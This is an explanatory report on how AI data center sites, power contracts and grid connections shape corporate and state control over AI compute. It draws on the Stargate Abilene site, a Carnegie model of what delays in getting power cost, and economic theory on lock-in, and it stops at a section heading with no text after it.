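# How data center sites and long-term power contracts affect who controls AI compute

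## What an AI data center consists of and how long each part lasts

An AI data center is a group of buildings that houses, powers and cools the specialised computers used for AI. Some of these computers train models, which means running the long calculation that produces a model, and others run finished models for users. The capacity to do either is called "compute". The most capable models need so much compute that their developers rely on a small number of very large sites.

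Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). They argue that the countries hosting these sites will shape who controls AI and how people use it. If that is right, the land deals, power contracts and grid connections that companies are securing now could matter long after today's chips are scrapped. The parts of a site wear out at very different speeds, so judging this argument requires some knowledge of what a site consists of.

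Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that serves OpenAI, covers 875 acres, more than 450 soccer fields, and needs about $32 billion of construction and computing equipment. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits. About 3,000 people were working at the site in July 2025.

### From the power plant to the chip

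Transmission lines carry electricity from power plants at high voltage because less energy is lost over long distances that way. Near the data center, the electricity enters a substation, a fenced yard of equipment where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and North American buyers now wait more than two years for one on average, and sometimes five.

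The law firm Pillsbury's *Guide to Data Centers* (2026) describes Blackacre, a 14-acre composite of several real sites that represents a normal commercial data center. Its substation covers 25,000 square feet and can handle 75 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 75 megawatts. The utility's switching station beside it covers the same area. Two transformer lines feed the buildings so that staff can shut one down without cutting the supply. Abilene's computers can already draw about eleven times as much power as Blackacre's substation can handle.

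Some sites generate power on their own land, which the industry calls on-site or "behind-the-meter" power. Abilene's developers planned to start with gas turbines and add a grid connection as the site grew. Data centers usually also keep diesel generators for emergencies. The plans for one data center serving Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, list 238.

Inside, the electricity powers racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, and uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove the heat from a 100-kilowatt rack, so pumps push liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it outdoors. Some sites then release the heat by evaporating water in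 cooling towers, while others blow air over refrigeration coils, which lets them reuse far more of their water.

Epoch AI estimates that a site at full load needs 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs draw. The other 1.44 watts go to other server components, networking, cooling, lighting and electrical losses. About 410 megawatts of a one-gigawatt supply therefore reach the GPUs.

### Units of power and compute

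Power is the rate at which something uses electricity. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026), equivalent to a steady draw of 1.2 kilowatts. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, enough for roughly 800 homes. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, the output of a typical nuclear plant. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

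A megawatt-hour is the energy one megawatt delivers in an hour. The household above would take about five weeks to use that much. In contracts, suppliers price electricity by the megawatt-hour, while a grid connection limits how many megawatts a site can draw at once.

Some published figures for data center capacity count only the computing equipment, while others count the whole facility. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 GW of capacity counting only computing equipment and 20.4 GW counting the whole facility. Their average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, since machines are sometimes idle or down for maintenance.

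Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which express any collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a GPU released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on peak speed and indicates little about how well the chips work together on a real task.

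The amount of compute a data center gets from each megawatt depends on its chips. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of computing equipment and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. Abilene has only 824 MW but the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, or over 50% more per megawatt. A power connection therefore gives a company capacity for compute, but how much compute it can run with that power depends on which chips it can buy.

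### The parties to one site

Several parties usually share ownership of a data center. At Blackacre, a subsidiary of an investment fund owns the land. A developer acquired the property and constructed the buildings, partly with borrowed money. An operating company affiliated with the developer leases the whole site, runs it, and rents space to technology companies, which may bring their own computers.

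Frontier sites divide these roles in a similar way, but among larger companies. At Abilene, Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Colossus 1 in Memphis is less typical because its owner, SpaceXAI, develops its own models, yet Epoch AI lists the user as Anthropic, a competitor. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used, mainly from the "hyperscalers", the few companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) with very large fleets of data centers.

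Other parties are involved outside the site. A utility owns the local wires and sells the electricity. A grid operator, such as ERCOT in Texas, balances supply and demand across a region and studies whether the network can take another large customer. Regulators set the rules for electricity prices and issue permits for land, air and water. The host state, meaning the country where the site is located, can tax the site, regulate it or, in the extreme case, seize it.

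### How long each layer lasts

Chips have the shortest lives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say chips are replaced every three to six years. Their financial model uses four years for chips and 15 for the building, power and cooling equipment. US data center leases have historically run for 10 to 15 years, as Fortune (2026) reported, though one large technology company's new leases range from one to 25 years. Many operators also sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy the output of a specific power plant.

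| Layer | Usual life or term | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 3 to 6 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Building, electrical plant and cooling | About 15 years | Modelling assumption by Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Lease on the building | 10 to 15 years | US practice, reported by Fortune |
| Power purchase agreement | 10 to 20 years | Common contract terms |
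| Gas plant or nuclear reactor | Decades | Engineering life and licensing practice |
| Grid connection | Often no end date | Continues while the customer meets its terms |
| Water right | Often no end date | Depends on local law and continued use |

The lower rows are rules of thumb, and individual deals depart from them. The figure in the top row is disputed. Hyperscalers depreciate their hardware over five or six years, while critics put its useful life nearer three. GPUs can physically run for much longer than six years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). For comparison, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) gives a figure of 40 to 45 years for steel mills and railway tracks.

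Chip rental prices fall quickly. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $2.75 in mid-September 2026. The older A100, launched on Amazon's cloud in 2020, still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs only about $0.40 an hour to run, by Zeoli's figures. An owner with spare electricity therefore has good reason to keep old chips, but one short of electricity has reason to replace them, because newer chips could make better use of the same power. Four years is a reasonable guess for how long chips remain in use at a site kept at the frontier, but it is probably too short for the world's chips as a whole.

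The 15-year figure for buildings is also uncertain. Companies' accounts spread the cost of a shell over as much as 40 years, but the equipment inside can become unsuitable much sooner. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that new chips are not drop-in replacements and may need new buildings, power and cooling. The increase from 10 to 100 kilowatts per rack is one such change. A site's power and water connections seem to last longer. When Google took over an old mill in Finland, it could reuse the power connection, the pumps and pipes, and a 450-metre granite seawater tunnel, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*.

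### One contract, five generations of chips

Suppose a site opens in 2027 with a 20-year power contract and its owner replaces the chips every four years. The contract would cover five generations of chips, installed in 2027, 2031, 2035, 2039 and 2043, with the last set retired in 2047 as the contract ends. It would cover almost seven generations if the chips were replaced every three years, or between three and four if they were replaced every six.

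Later generations of chips may differ from the first. The owner could change chip supplier in 2031 and rent the site to a different AI company in 2035, and a government could stop the export of the chips due in 2039. The site would still receive electricity on the same terms throughout.

The costs run the opposite way to the lifetimes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, land included. That makes the hardware a little under 70%. Research by Bank of America puts it at about 80%, rising to 84% with Nvidia's Rubin chips. Power plants come on top, but they do not change the picture much. McKinsey's estimate for generation and transmission, which appears in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies*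 (2025), is $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for a range of gas and solar supplies. (A new reactor would cost a good deal more.)

These figures allow a rough budget for a one-gigawatt version of the 20-year example. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find, with high uncertainty, that chips' gains in work done per watt and their falling price per unit of work about cancel out. Refilling the same megawatts would then cost about the same each time, so five generations of chips would come to $150 billion. The rest of the site would add $28 billion, on the pessimistic assumption that the owner has to rebuild all of it once. At the price and usage that Epoch AI assumes in a cost model of a one-gigawatt site, electricity would cost about $590 million a year, or $12 billion over the whole contract, which is less than half the cost of one set of chips. Computing hardware makes up nearly four-fifths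 of the total, before any discounting of future payments.

The cost of the long-lived parts probably doesn't determine who controls compute, because a rival that can raise $30 billion for chips every four years can presumably also pay for a substation and a power contract. If these parts do matter, the most likely reason is the time they take to obtain. Chips can arrive within months of an order when supply allows, while a grid connection may take years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a US data center more than a doubling of its electricity price would.

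## What control and lock-in mean, and the argument stated in steps

If a grid connection takes years to get, a company that already has one may have an advantage over one still waiting. Whether that advantage could decide who controls AI compute for decades depends on what control means and on how a lasting advantage differs from a head start.

### Five forms of control

Control over compute is the power to decide who uses it and for what. A company or government can hold that power in several ways:

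- Owning the land, the building or the chips. An owner can sell, lease or replace them, but a lease gives up most decisions until it ends.
- Operating the site, or the cloud service that runs on it. An operator admits customers, sees how much compute they use and can suspend them.
- Using the compute under a contract. The user chooses which models to train or run, within the contract's terms.
- Governing the site or its operator by law. A state can tax, license or inspect a site, or order a company to hand over data.
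- Being able to cut the compute off, for example by stopping its electricity, its network access or its supply of new chips.

Regulators are interested in operators because operators deal with every customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that governments should require cloud companies to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what their customers report and enforce the rules. Renting out compute also preserves some control that is lost when chips are sold. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that a government can decide which countries may import a chip but has no direct control over where the buyer sends it next. A cloud provider, by contrast, can refuse customers based on their location.

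Two states may each have a legal claim on the same data center. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of 775 data center projects outside the United States, warn that neither claim alone gives a state control. A state also needs a way to enforce its orders, and the result depends on whether the company cooperates and what agreements the governments have made. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty from "operational sovereignty", which is the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it.

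### Who does what at Stargate Abilene

Abilene's developers originally planned to use the site for cryptocurrency mining. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate an AI data center there, with funding from the asset manager Blue Owl and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure. The project grew to eight buildings and $15 billion, including construction loans that JPMorgan Chase arranged, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), published by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

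According to press reports quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site. Oracle has a 15-year lease on the whole site. Stargate, the venture the site is named after, had not invested in it at the time. By September 2026 Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November.

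Ownership is split between Crusoe and Blue Owl, which own the buildings, and Oracle, which owns the chips. Operation is also split, with Crusoe running the facility and Oracle running the cloud service that OpenAI uses. All of these companies are American and the site is in Texas, so the US government has jurisdiction under both the territorial and nationality principles.

Several parties could cut off or reduce the compute. Oracle could suspend OpenAI's service, Crusoe could switch off the cooling, and the grid operator could order the site to draw less power. Contracts presumably limit when Oracle and Crusoe may do this. The site's own 350 MW gas plant, which Oracle has described as a backup, would cover less than a third of the 1.2 GW the eight buildings need at full load.

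In March 2026 OpenAI decided not to expand at Abilene. Crusoe agreed to build two more buildings there for Microsoft instead, with a new 900 MW power plant beside them (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere, and it had more than half a dozen US sites under development. Microsoft had once been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI turned to Oracle after growing dissatisfied with how much capacity Microsoft could offer, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center*.

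Crusoe's position gave it power over who got the next two buildings, but it has much less over the first eight because Oracle's lease runs until about 2040. A site's owner seems to have the most control when it signs a tenant or expands, and little in between.

### A US-run site in a third country

The two legal principles give different countries a claim over Amazon's data center in Bahrain. Amazon operates it, and customers use it under contract. Bahrain has the territorial claim and can send officials to the building. The United States has the nationality claim, which it can enforce against Amazon's headquarters and staff in the United States.

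The US CLOUD Act of 2018, one example of a nationality claim, lets American law enforcement compel American companies to produce data wherever they store it. According to the newsletter essay *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft France confirmed under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be kept from US authorities. Customers of one Microsoft service can now hold their own encryption keys, which makes their data unreadable to Microsoft. But the keys would not keep the service running if the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any such order affecting Europe. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) read these promises as an admission that the exposure to US law remains.

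A state can stop a data center from operating even if it has no legal claim to it. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes damaged structures and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported US military and intelligence operations. This account comes from Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a project that Google's philanthropic arm funds.

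Hosting a data center alone seems to give a state more power to obstruct or tax a use of compute than to obtain compute for its own purposes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the example of a Microsoft data center in Kenya. The Kenyan government would not automatically control the models Microsoft trained there, and any model running locally would fall behind without updates from its provider. The government could, however, tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and make it keep certain data in the country. Anything more has to come from the deal the state negotiates with the company.

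### When an early choice becomes lock-in

Lock-in means that an early choice persists because switching costs more than staying, even if a better option has appeared. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used QWERTY machines. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard, although newer typewriters no longer needed it to stop their keys from jamming.

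David identifies three conditions behind this outcome: the parts of the system had to fit each other, each user gained when others made the same choice, and the investment (a typist's training) was hard to undo. Railway gauges also meet these conditions. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that tracks and trains wear out at different times, so a railway always replaces one to fit the other, and the gauge stays the same after both have been replaced.

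A data center is only partly like a railway gauge. Its power connection outlasts many sets of chips, but chip designers do not have to fit their products to old buildings. An old site can therefore become a burden, which rarely happens with an old gauge that all the neighboring railways use.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models how small early events can decide the winner. In a version with numbers that Puffert gives, people choose in turn between technologies A and B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers who have already chosen A and B. Someone who naturally prefers B gets:

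- 8 + *a*/10 from choosing A
- 10 + *b*/10 from choosing B

Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. If a few more people who prefer B had happened to choose early, B could have won instead.

For compute, the closest equivalent to this feedback is a commercial loop. More compute helps a developer build better models, which bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this loop and a local one, in which data centers attract researchers whose discoveries attract more investment. But the commercial loop depends on the company's models and income, so the company could take its advantage to a new site, as OpenAI did when it expanded elsewhere. If a site itself produces lock-in, the more likely reason is that rivals cannot get an equivalent one.

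Economists disagree about how often lock-in leaves people with a bad choice. Arthur also considers a case where A is worth 10 + *a*/10 to everyone and B is worth 4 + 3*b*/10. The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4, and so does everyone after them. But B would have been better once about 30 people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that people can often foresee such a mistake. B's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also argue that if the costs of switching exceed the benefits, not switching is the efficient choice.

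Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first and mildest, an early decision has lasting effects, but the person who made it took them into account. Their example is a factory's power system, which may shape what the factory does for decades. In the second, the choice turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known. In the third, people knew of a better option and could feasibly have taken it. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens often. They also dispute David's main example, the QWERTY keyboard. Studies they cite put the rival Dvorak keyboard's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY was a highly efficient answer to the problems of its time.

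On this view, most data center commitments fall under the mildest of the three degrees. A company that signs a 20-year power contract knows how long it is committing for, and a site that looks second-best in 2035 may still be good enough to keep. These are good reasons not to call every durable asset a trap. But Puffert points out that path dependence can also decide which firms win and which lose, a question the three degrees leave out. An outcome could be efficient for the industry as a whole and still leave most of the world's frontier compute with whichever companies and countries moved first.

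Lock-in also differs from a head start, market concentration and a long contract, though each can look like lock-in in any one year's data. A head start is a lead that rivals can close by building for longer. Market concentration means that a few companies hold most of the compute, but they need not be the same companies ten years later. A long contract binds its parties until it expires, and often they can sell it or pay to leave. Puffert calls the persistence of durable equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. Showing lock-in would require finding a company or country still ahead in, say, 2040 because of rights it obtained in the 2020s, while rivals with as much money and equally good chips could not catch up.

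### The argument in five steps

The claim that today's sites and power contracts will settle who controls frontier compute for decades requires all of the following to be true.

1. **Power by a given date limits frontier compute.** Developers would have more compute if they could get electricity sooner. OpenAI's move from Microsoft to Oracle in search of capacity fits this, although the shortage may have been partly one of chips. Powered buildings standing empty for lack of chips would be strong evidence against it. So would developers being able to get power quickly almost anywhere by paying a little more.

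2. **Rights to power, water and land are scarce, long and exclusive.** This fails if utilities can add enough capacity within a few years, if regulators can take back rights that their holders are not using, or if several companies can share the same connection. Microsoft's new buildings at Abilene come with their own 900 MW plant, which suggests that a rich latecomer can sometimes get around the grid. It still needed land, a gas supply and turbines.

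3. **Holders keep their advantage as chips turn over.** If the leading holders of compute change from one generation of chips to the next, or if early sites need such extensive rebuilding that a new site is just as quick, this step is wrong. Brookings expects dependence on foreign sites to be hard to unwind because moving is so costly. Its main support is a comparison with chip manufacturing in Taiwan, which it calls imperfect. Aluminium smelters, which also settled near cheap power, provide a longer record.

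4. **Holding the site or the power gives control of the compute.** Abilene already counts against the simplest version, since its owners have leased the first eight buildings to Oracle and cannot freely choose another user. A weaker version would survive if owners regain that choice whenever a lease ends or a site expands. Even that would fail if tenants could easily move to equivalent sites, or if the government of the operator's home country could overrule the owner and the host.

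5. **The resulting distribution of compute sets what governments can regulate and verify.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk money into its territory. They also accept that the countries where the leading developers are based have the first claim on setting the rules. If governments could regulate just as well through developers or chip makers, the location of the sites would matter much less. It would also matter less if inspectors could not tell what the computers were doing, or if developers could spread their work across many small sites that nobody had counted.

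If each step had an 80% chance of being true and the steps were independent, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance. The steps are not independent, though, and some failures would weaken the argument more than others. If the third step fails, the claim would cover perhaps one or two generations of chips instead of decades, but governments could still regulate the sites that exist today. If the fourth fails, companies could hold the same sites for 40 years and have little say over the AI that runs in them.

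## Why the date of getting power can matter more than its price

If the power available by a given date limits frontier compute, as step 1 of the argument holds, a company should lose a lot by waiting for electricity and be willing to pay well above the usual price to avoid the wait. A financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, published by Carnegie in June 2026, estimates both amounts.

### The Carnegie model

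The model simulates a 100 MW data center over twelve years in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. A hyperscaler pays for the site out of its own profits and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, replacing them every four years. Each chip is in use 70% of the time, and its rent starts at $10 an hour and falls as newer chips come out. The owner either waits for a grid connection or starts with its own gas turbines or engines and joins the grid later. The headline results are averages of these two cases.

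The model subtracts the site's costs, including construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes, from its revenue. It assumes that after twelve years the site is worth eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. It discounts future money by 6% a year after inflation, roughly what capital costs a large technology company. On these assumptions, the US site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value disappears when one assumption changes.

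| Change to the US site | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
| Turbines cost twice as much (on-site power only) | 168 |
| Natural gas price doubles (on-site power only) | 20 |

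Electricity prices matter less than a year's delay because the chips bring in so much revenue. At the model's US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 100 MW continuously for a year costs about $66 million. Once the site reaches full capacity, its revenue starts at nearly $200 million a month. By these figures, an owner could pay about 2.2 times the normal electricity price for the life of the site and still break even if that opened the site a year earlier.

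Land matters even less, at around 1% of the upfront cost. Land that already has access to power sells for much more than other land, which suggests that buyers pay to get power sooner.

### Where the cost of delay comes from

Most of the loss comes from receiving the same money later. At the initial rate, a year at full capacity brings in about $2.4 billion. If that money arrives a year late, its present value is $2.4 billion ÷ 1.06, or $2.26 billion, a loss of about $140 million. The delay also pushes back every later year. Moving the site's entire stream of revenue and costs back by one year reduces its value to:

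$10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $9.43 billion

The loss is about $570 million, close to the model's $543 million, so the modelled cost of a year's delay comes almost entirely from discounting the whole project at 6%. A developer that pays 10% for its capital would lose about 9% of its project's value from the same delay.

Delay can also leave capital idle. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a late grid connection may tie up only the money already spent on land, buildings and labor. The delay would cost far more if the owner had agreed to take the chips on a fixed date. At Epoch AI's typical prices, the computing hardware for a site this size costs roughly $3 billion. Storing it for a year would cost about $180 million at a 6% cost of capital, and the chips would lose one of their four useful years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect chips arriving before power to become a bigger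 problem as operators sign longer contracts with chip designers. Delays can also lead lenders to renegotiate or abandon a deal.

A delay in getting power also puts a developer behind its competitors. Developers that get compute earlier can build and sell AI models earlier, then spend the revenue on more compute. The economic model values compute at its rental price, so it includes this advantage only to the extent that customers already pay for it in the rent.

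The advantage of getting power early could be large in a market growing this fast. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by rough indicators such as the amount of text that Google's models process. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A developer short of compute that quarter could have permanently lost customers to a rival. A continuing shortage would make delay less harmful to a company that only rents out chips, because rents would still be high when its late site opened.

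### Time to power by country

The model's estimates of time to power vary almost twofold between countries.

| Country | Months from project approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years. They exclude the time spent choosing a site and getting early permits, and they end when the first chips start running. Reaching full capacity takes about another year.

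The US estimate has the best evidence. Of 20 sites in Epoch AI's records with a known start date, those relying mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months and those relying on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because the wait for the grid had grown and Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects. The average of the two adjusted figures is 24 months.

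There is less evidence from other countries. The UAE estimate depends largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, and the estimate for India's grid depends mainly on two sites built by one company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States, though they think the order of the countries is meaningful.

The UAE ranks first for the value of a site, 3.5% ahead of the United States, before accounting for war in the region. Germany ranks last. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects opened nine months sooner, and India would rise from fifth to second if its projects opened a year sooner.

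These reversals happen partly because the leading countries' sites are so close in value. A one-year delay lowers the value of the US site by about 5.5%, enough to put it below India's. The countries in second to fifth place must therefore be within about 5.5% of each other. A company with another reason to prefer one of them, such as local customers or a friendly government, would often lose little value by choosing it.

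### How far the results depend on revenue and scale

Revenue affects the value of a site more than location does. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, which is more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. At that rate, renting out chips for $9 an hour instead of $10 would reduce the value by about 17%, three times the effect of a year's delay. The $10 figure is a judgment based on an advertised price of $10.50 in May 2026, and large customers with long contracts usually pay less than advertised prices.

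The main results also assume that chips earn the same everywhere. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips, most countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korea's prices were 23% higher. If a new South Korean site could earn that much more, the extra revenue would be several times the cost of waiting 16 additional months for power. These prices are for running models, not training them, and new data centers could push prices down. Still, the comparison suggests that a country with strong demand could be a better place to build than one that provides power sooner but lacks that demand. There is a strong case that time to power is the most important cost governments can influence, but local prices may affect a site's value more.

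The model is less reliable for short delays. A six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a one-year delay, because the model counts money in whole years and a small change in timing can move a large chip purchase from one year to the next. The site's total value is also sensitive to its assumed value after year twelve.

A 100 MW site is no longer at the frontier. The largest AI data centers reached that size in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest was about ten times bigger. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record has doubled every ten months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the finances of a 1 GW site would be similar to those of a 100 MW site because most costs rise in proportion to the number of chips. But they also say that on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts and becomes difficult for several gigawatts, so a frontier site may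 have fewer ways to avoid a long wait for the grid.

### Whether power limits growth in the United States

When buyers pay a high price to get power sooner, that shows power is scarce at particular places and times. Researchers disagree about whether the United States will run out of power for its chips, and the high price doesn't show that it will.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the bottleneck and expects demand to keep growing, even if efficiency gains like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek affect particular companies. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, which it attributes to shortages of power equipment. The magazine Works in Progress argues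 that the US has enough energy but cannot connect new power plants and data centers to the grid quickly enough.

Some of these delays have other causes. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, also lists labor shortages and slow permits. A site without enough electricians would open late even if the grid had enough power.

Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued in Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In July 2026, Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, concluded that US supply will "probably" keep up. The main reason is that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can afford expensive power too. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data center in 122 days.

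Data centers could also free capacity on the existing grid by using less power when other demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% at those times would free 76 GW. For comparison, US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Ostrovsky accepts that grid connections have held companies back, and that data centers would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy.

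The essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes a similar argument about turbine makers. Power generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost, so paying twice as much for it could be worthwhile if it arrived sooner. If companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of generation, the extra money would cover the main turbine manufacturers' current capital spending for 20 years. That should give manufacturers ample reason to expand.

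Carnegie and Epoch AI agree that power is cheap relative to what chips earn. They reach different conclusions partly because Carnegie models the value of opening one site earlier, while Ostrovsky asks whether the whole country can supply enough power. One company can pay more to get a turbine sooner, but if every company offers the same premium, some still have to wait until factories produce more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centers, forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas power a year in 2026 and 2027, with more from 2028. Power therefore looks like a real limit on how quickly some sites can open over the next couple of years, but it is much less certain to limit US compute in the 2030s.

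Chips may be the scarcer input by then. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that scaling up US power "will not be a problem". He expected a severe shortage of memory chips and thought the main constraint by 2030 would be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. China already has more than enough power for all the AI chips it can make.

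The price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to late May, according to Epoch AI, but a shortage of either chips or power could cause that. How long delivered chips wait to be switched on is a better indication of which is scarce. CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. Chips were evidently not piling up there for lack of electricity. This is weak evidence, though, because companies tend to order chips for buildings that will soon be ready, so a power shortage might lead to smaller orders rather than full warehouses.

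The industry also grew very quickly in 2025 despite any limits on power, though it might have grown faster with more. Data centers' electricity use rose 17% that year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

### Early power without lasting control

xAI opened Colossus 1, a 140 MW site, in 122 days. Few companies have ever got power for so many chips so quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent the whole site and part of its successor, Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025. xAI's speed gave it a valuable property and a large income, and it is still expanding Colossus 2 for its own use. But Anthropic, a competitor with faster-growing revenue, now decides how to use Colossus 1's chips.

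Governments can also shorten the waits that make early power valuable. Texas regulators took 11 days to approve ten gas turbines for Stargate Abilene in January 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe delays in permitting and grid connection as policy choices that governments can revise. A country with long delays today could catch up by changing its rules, if enough equipment is available.

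The evidence for step 1 supports paying more to get power sooner, at least for the next few years. It doesn't show that getting power early will lead to decades of control. In the Carnegie model, a site that opens a year late could recover the lost value by earning about 3% more revenue than its rival. An advantage that small could shape control for decades only if early holders kept latecomers from getting power, or if the customers they won in the first year never left.

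## Places in the queue for a grid connection

The grid is where companies that came early are most likely to keep latecomers from getting power, because it can connect only so many large customers before someone has to build new lines and substations. Companies that want a connection therefore wait in a queue.

A place in the queue usually means that engineers study a company's request before later ones and give it a provisional connection date and a cost estimate. The company gets a right to electricity only when it signs an agreement with the utility, and it can use that right once the utility has built and switched on the connection. A place near the front may be worth a lot of money, but it is much easier to lose than a working connection.

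### Separate queues for power plants and data centers

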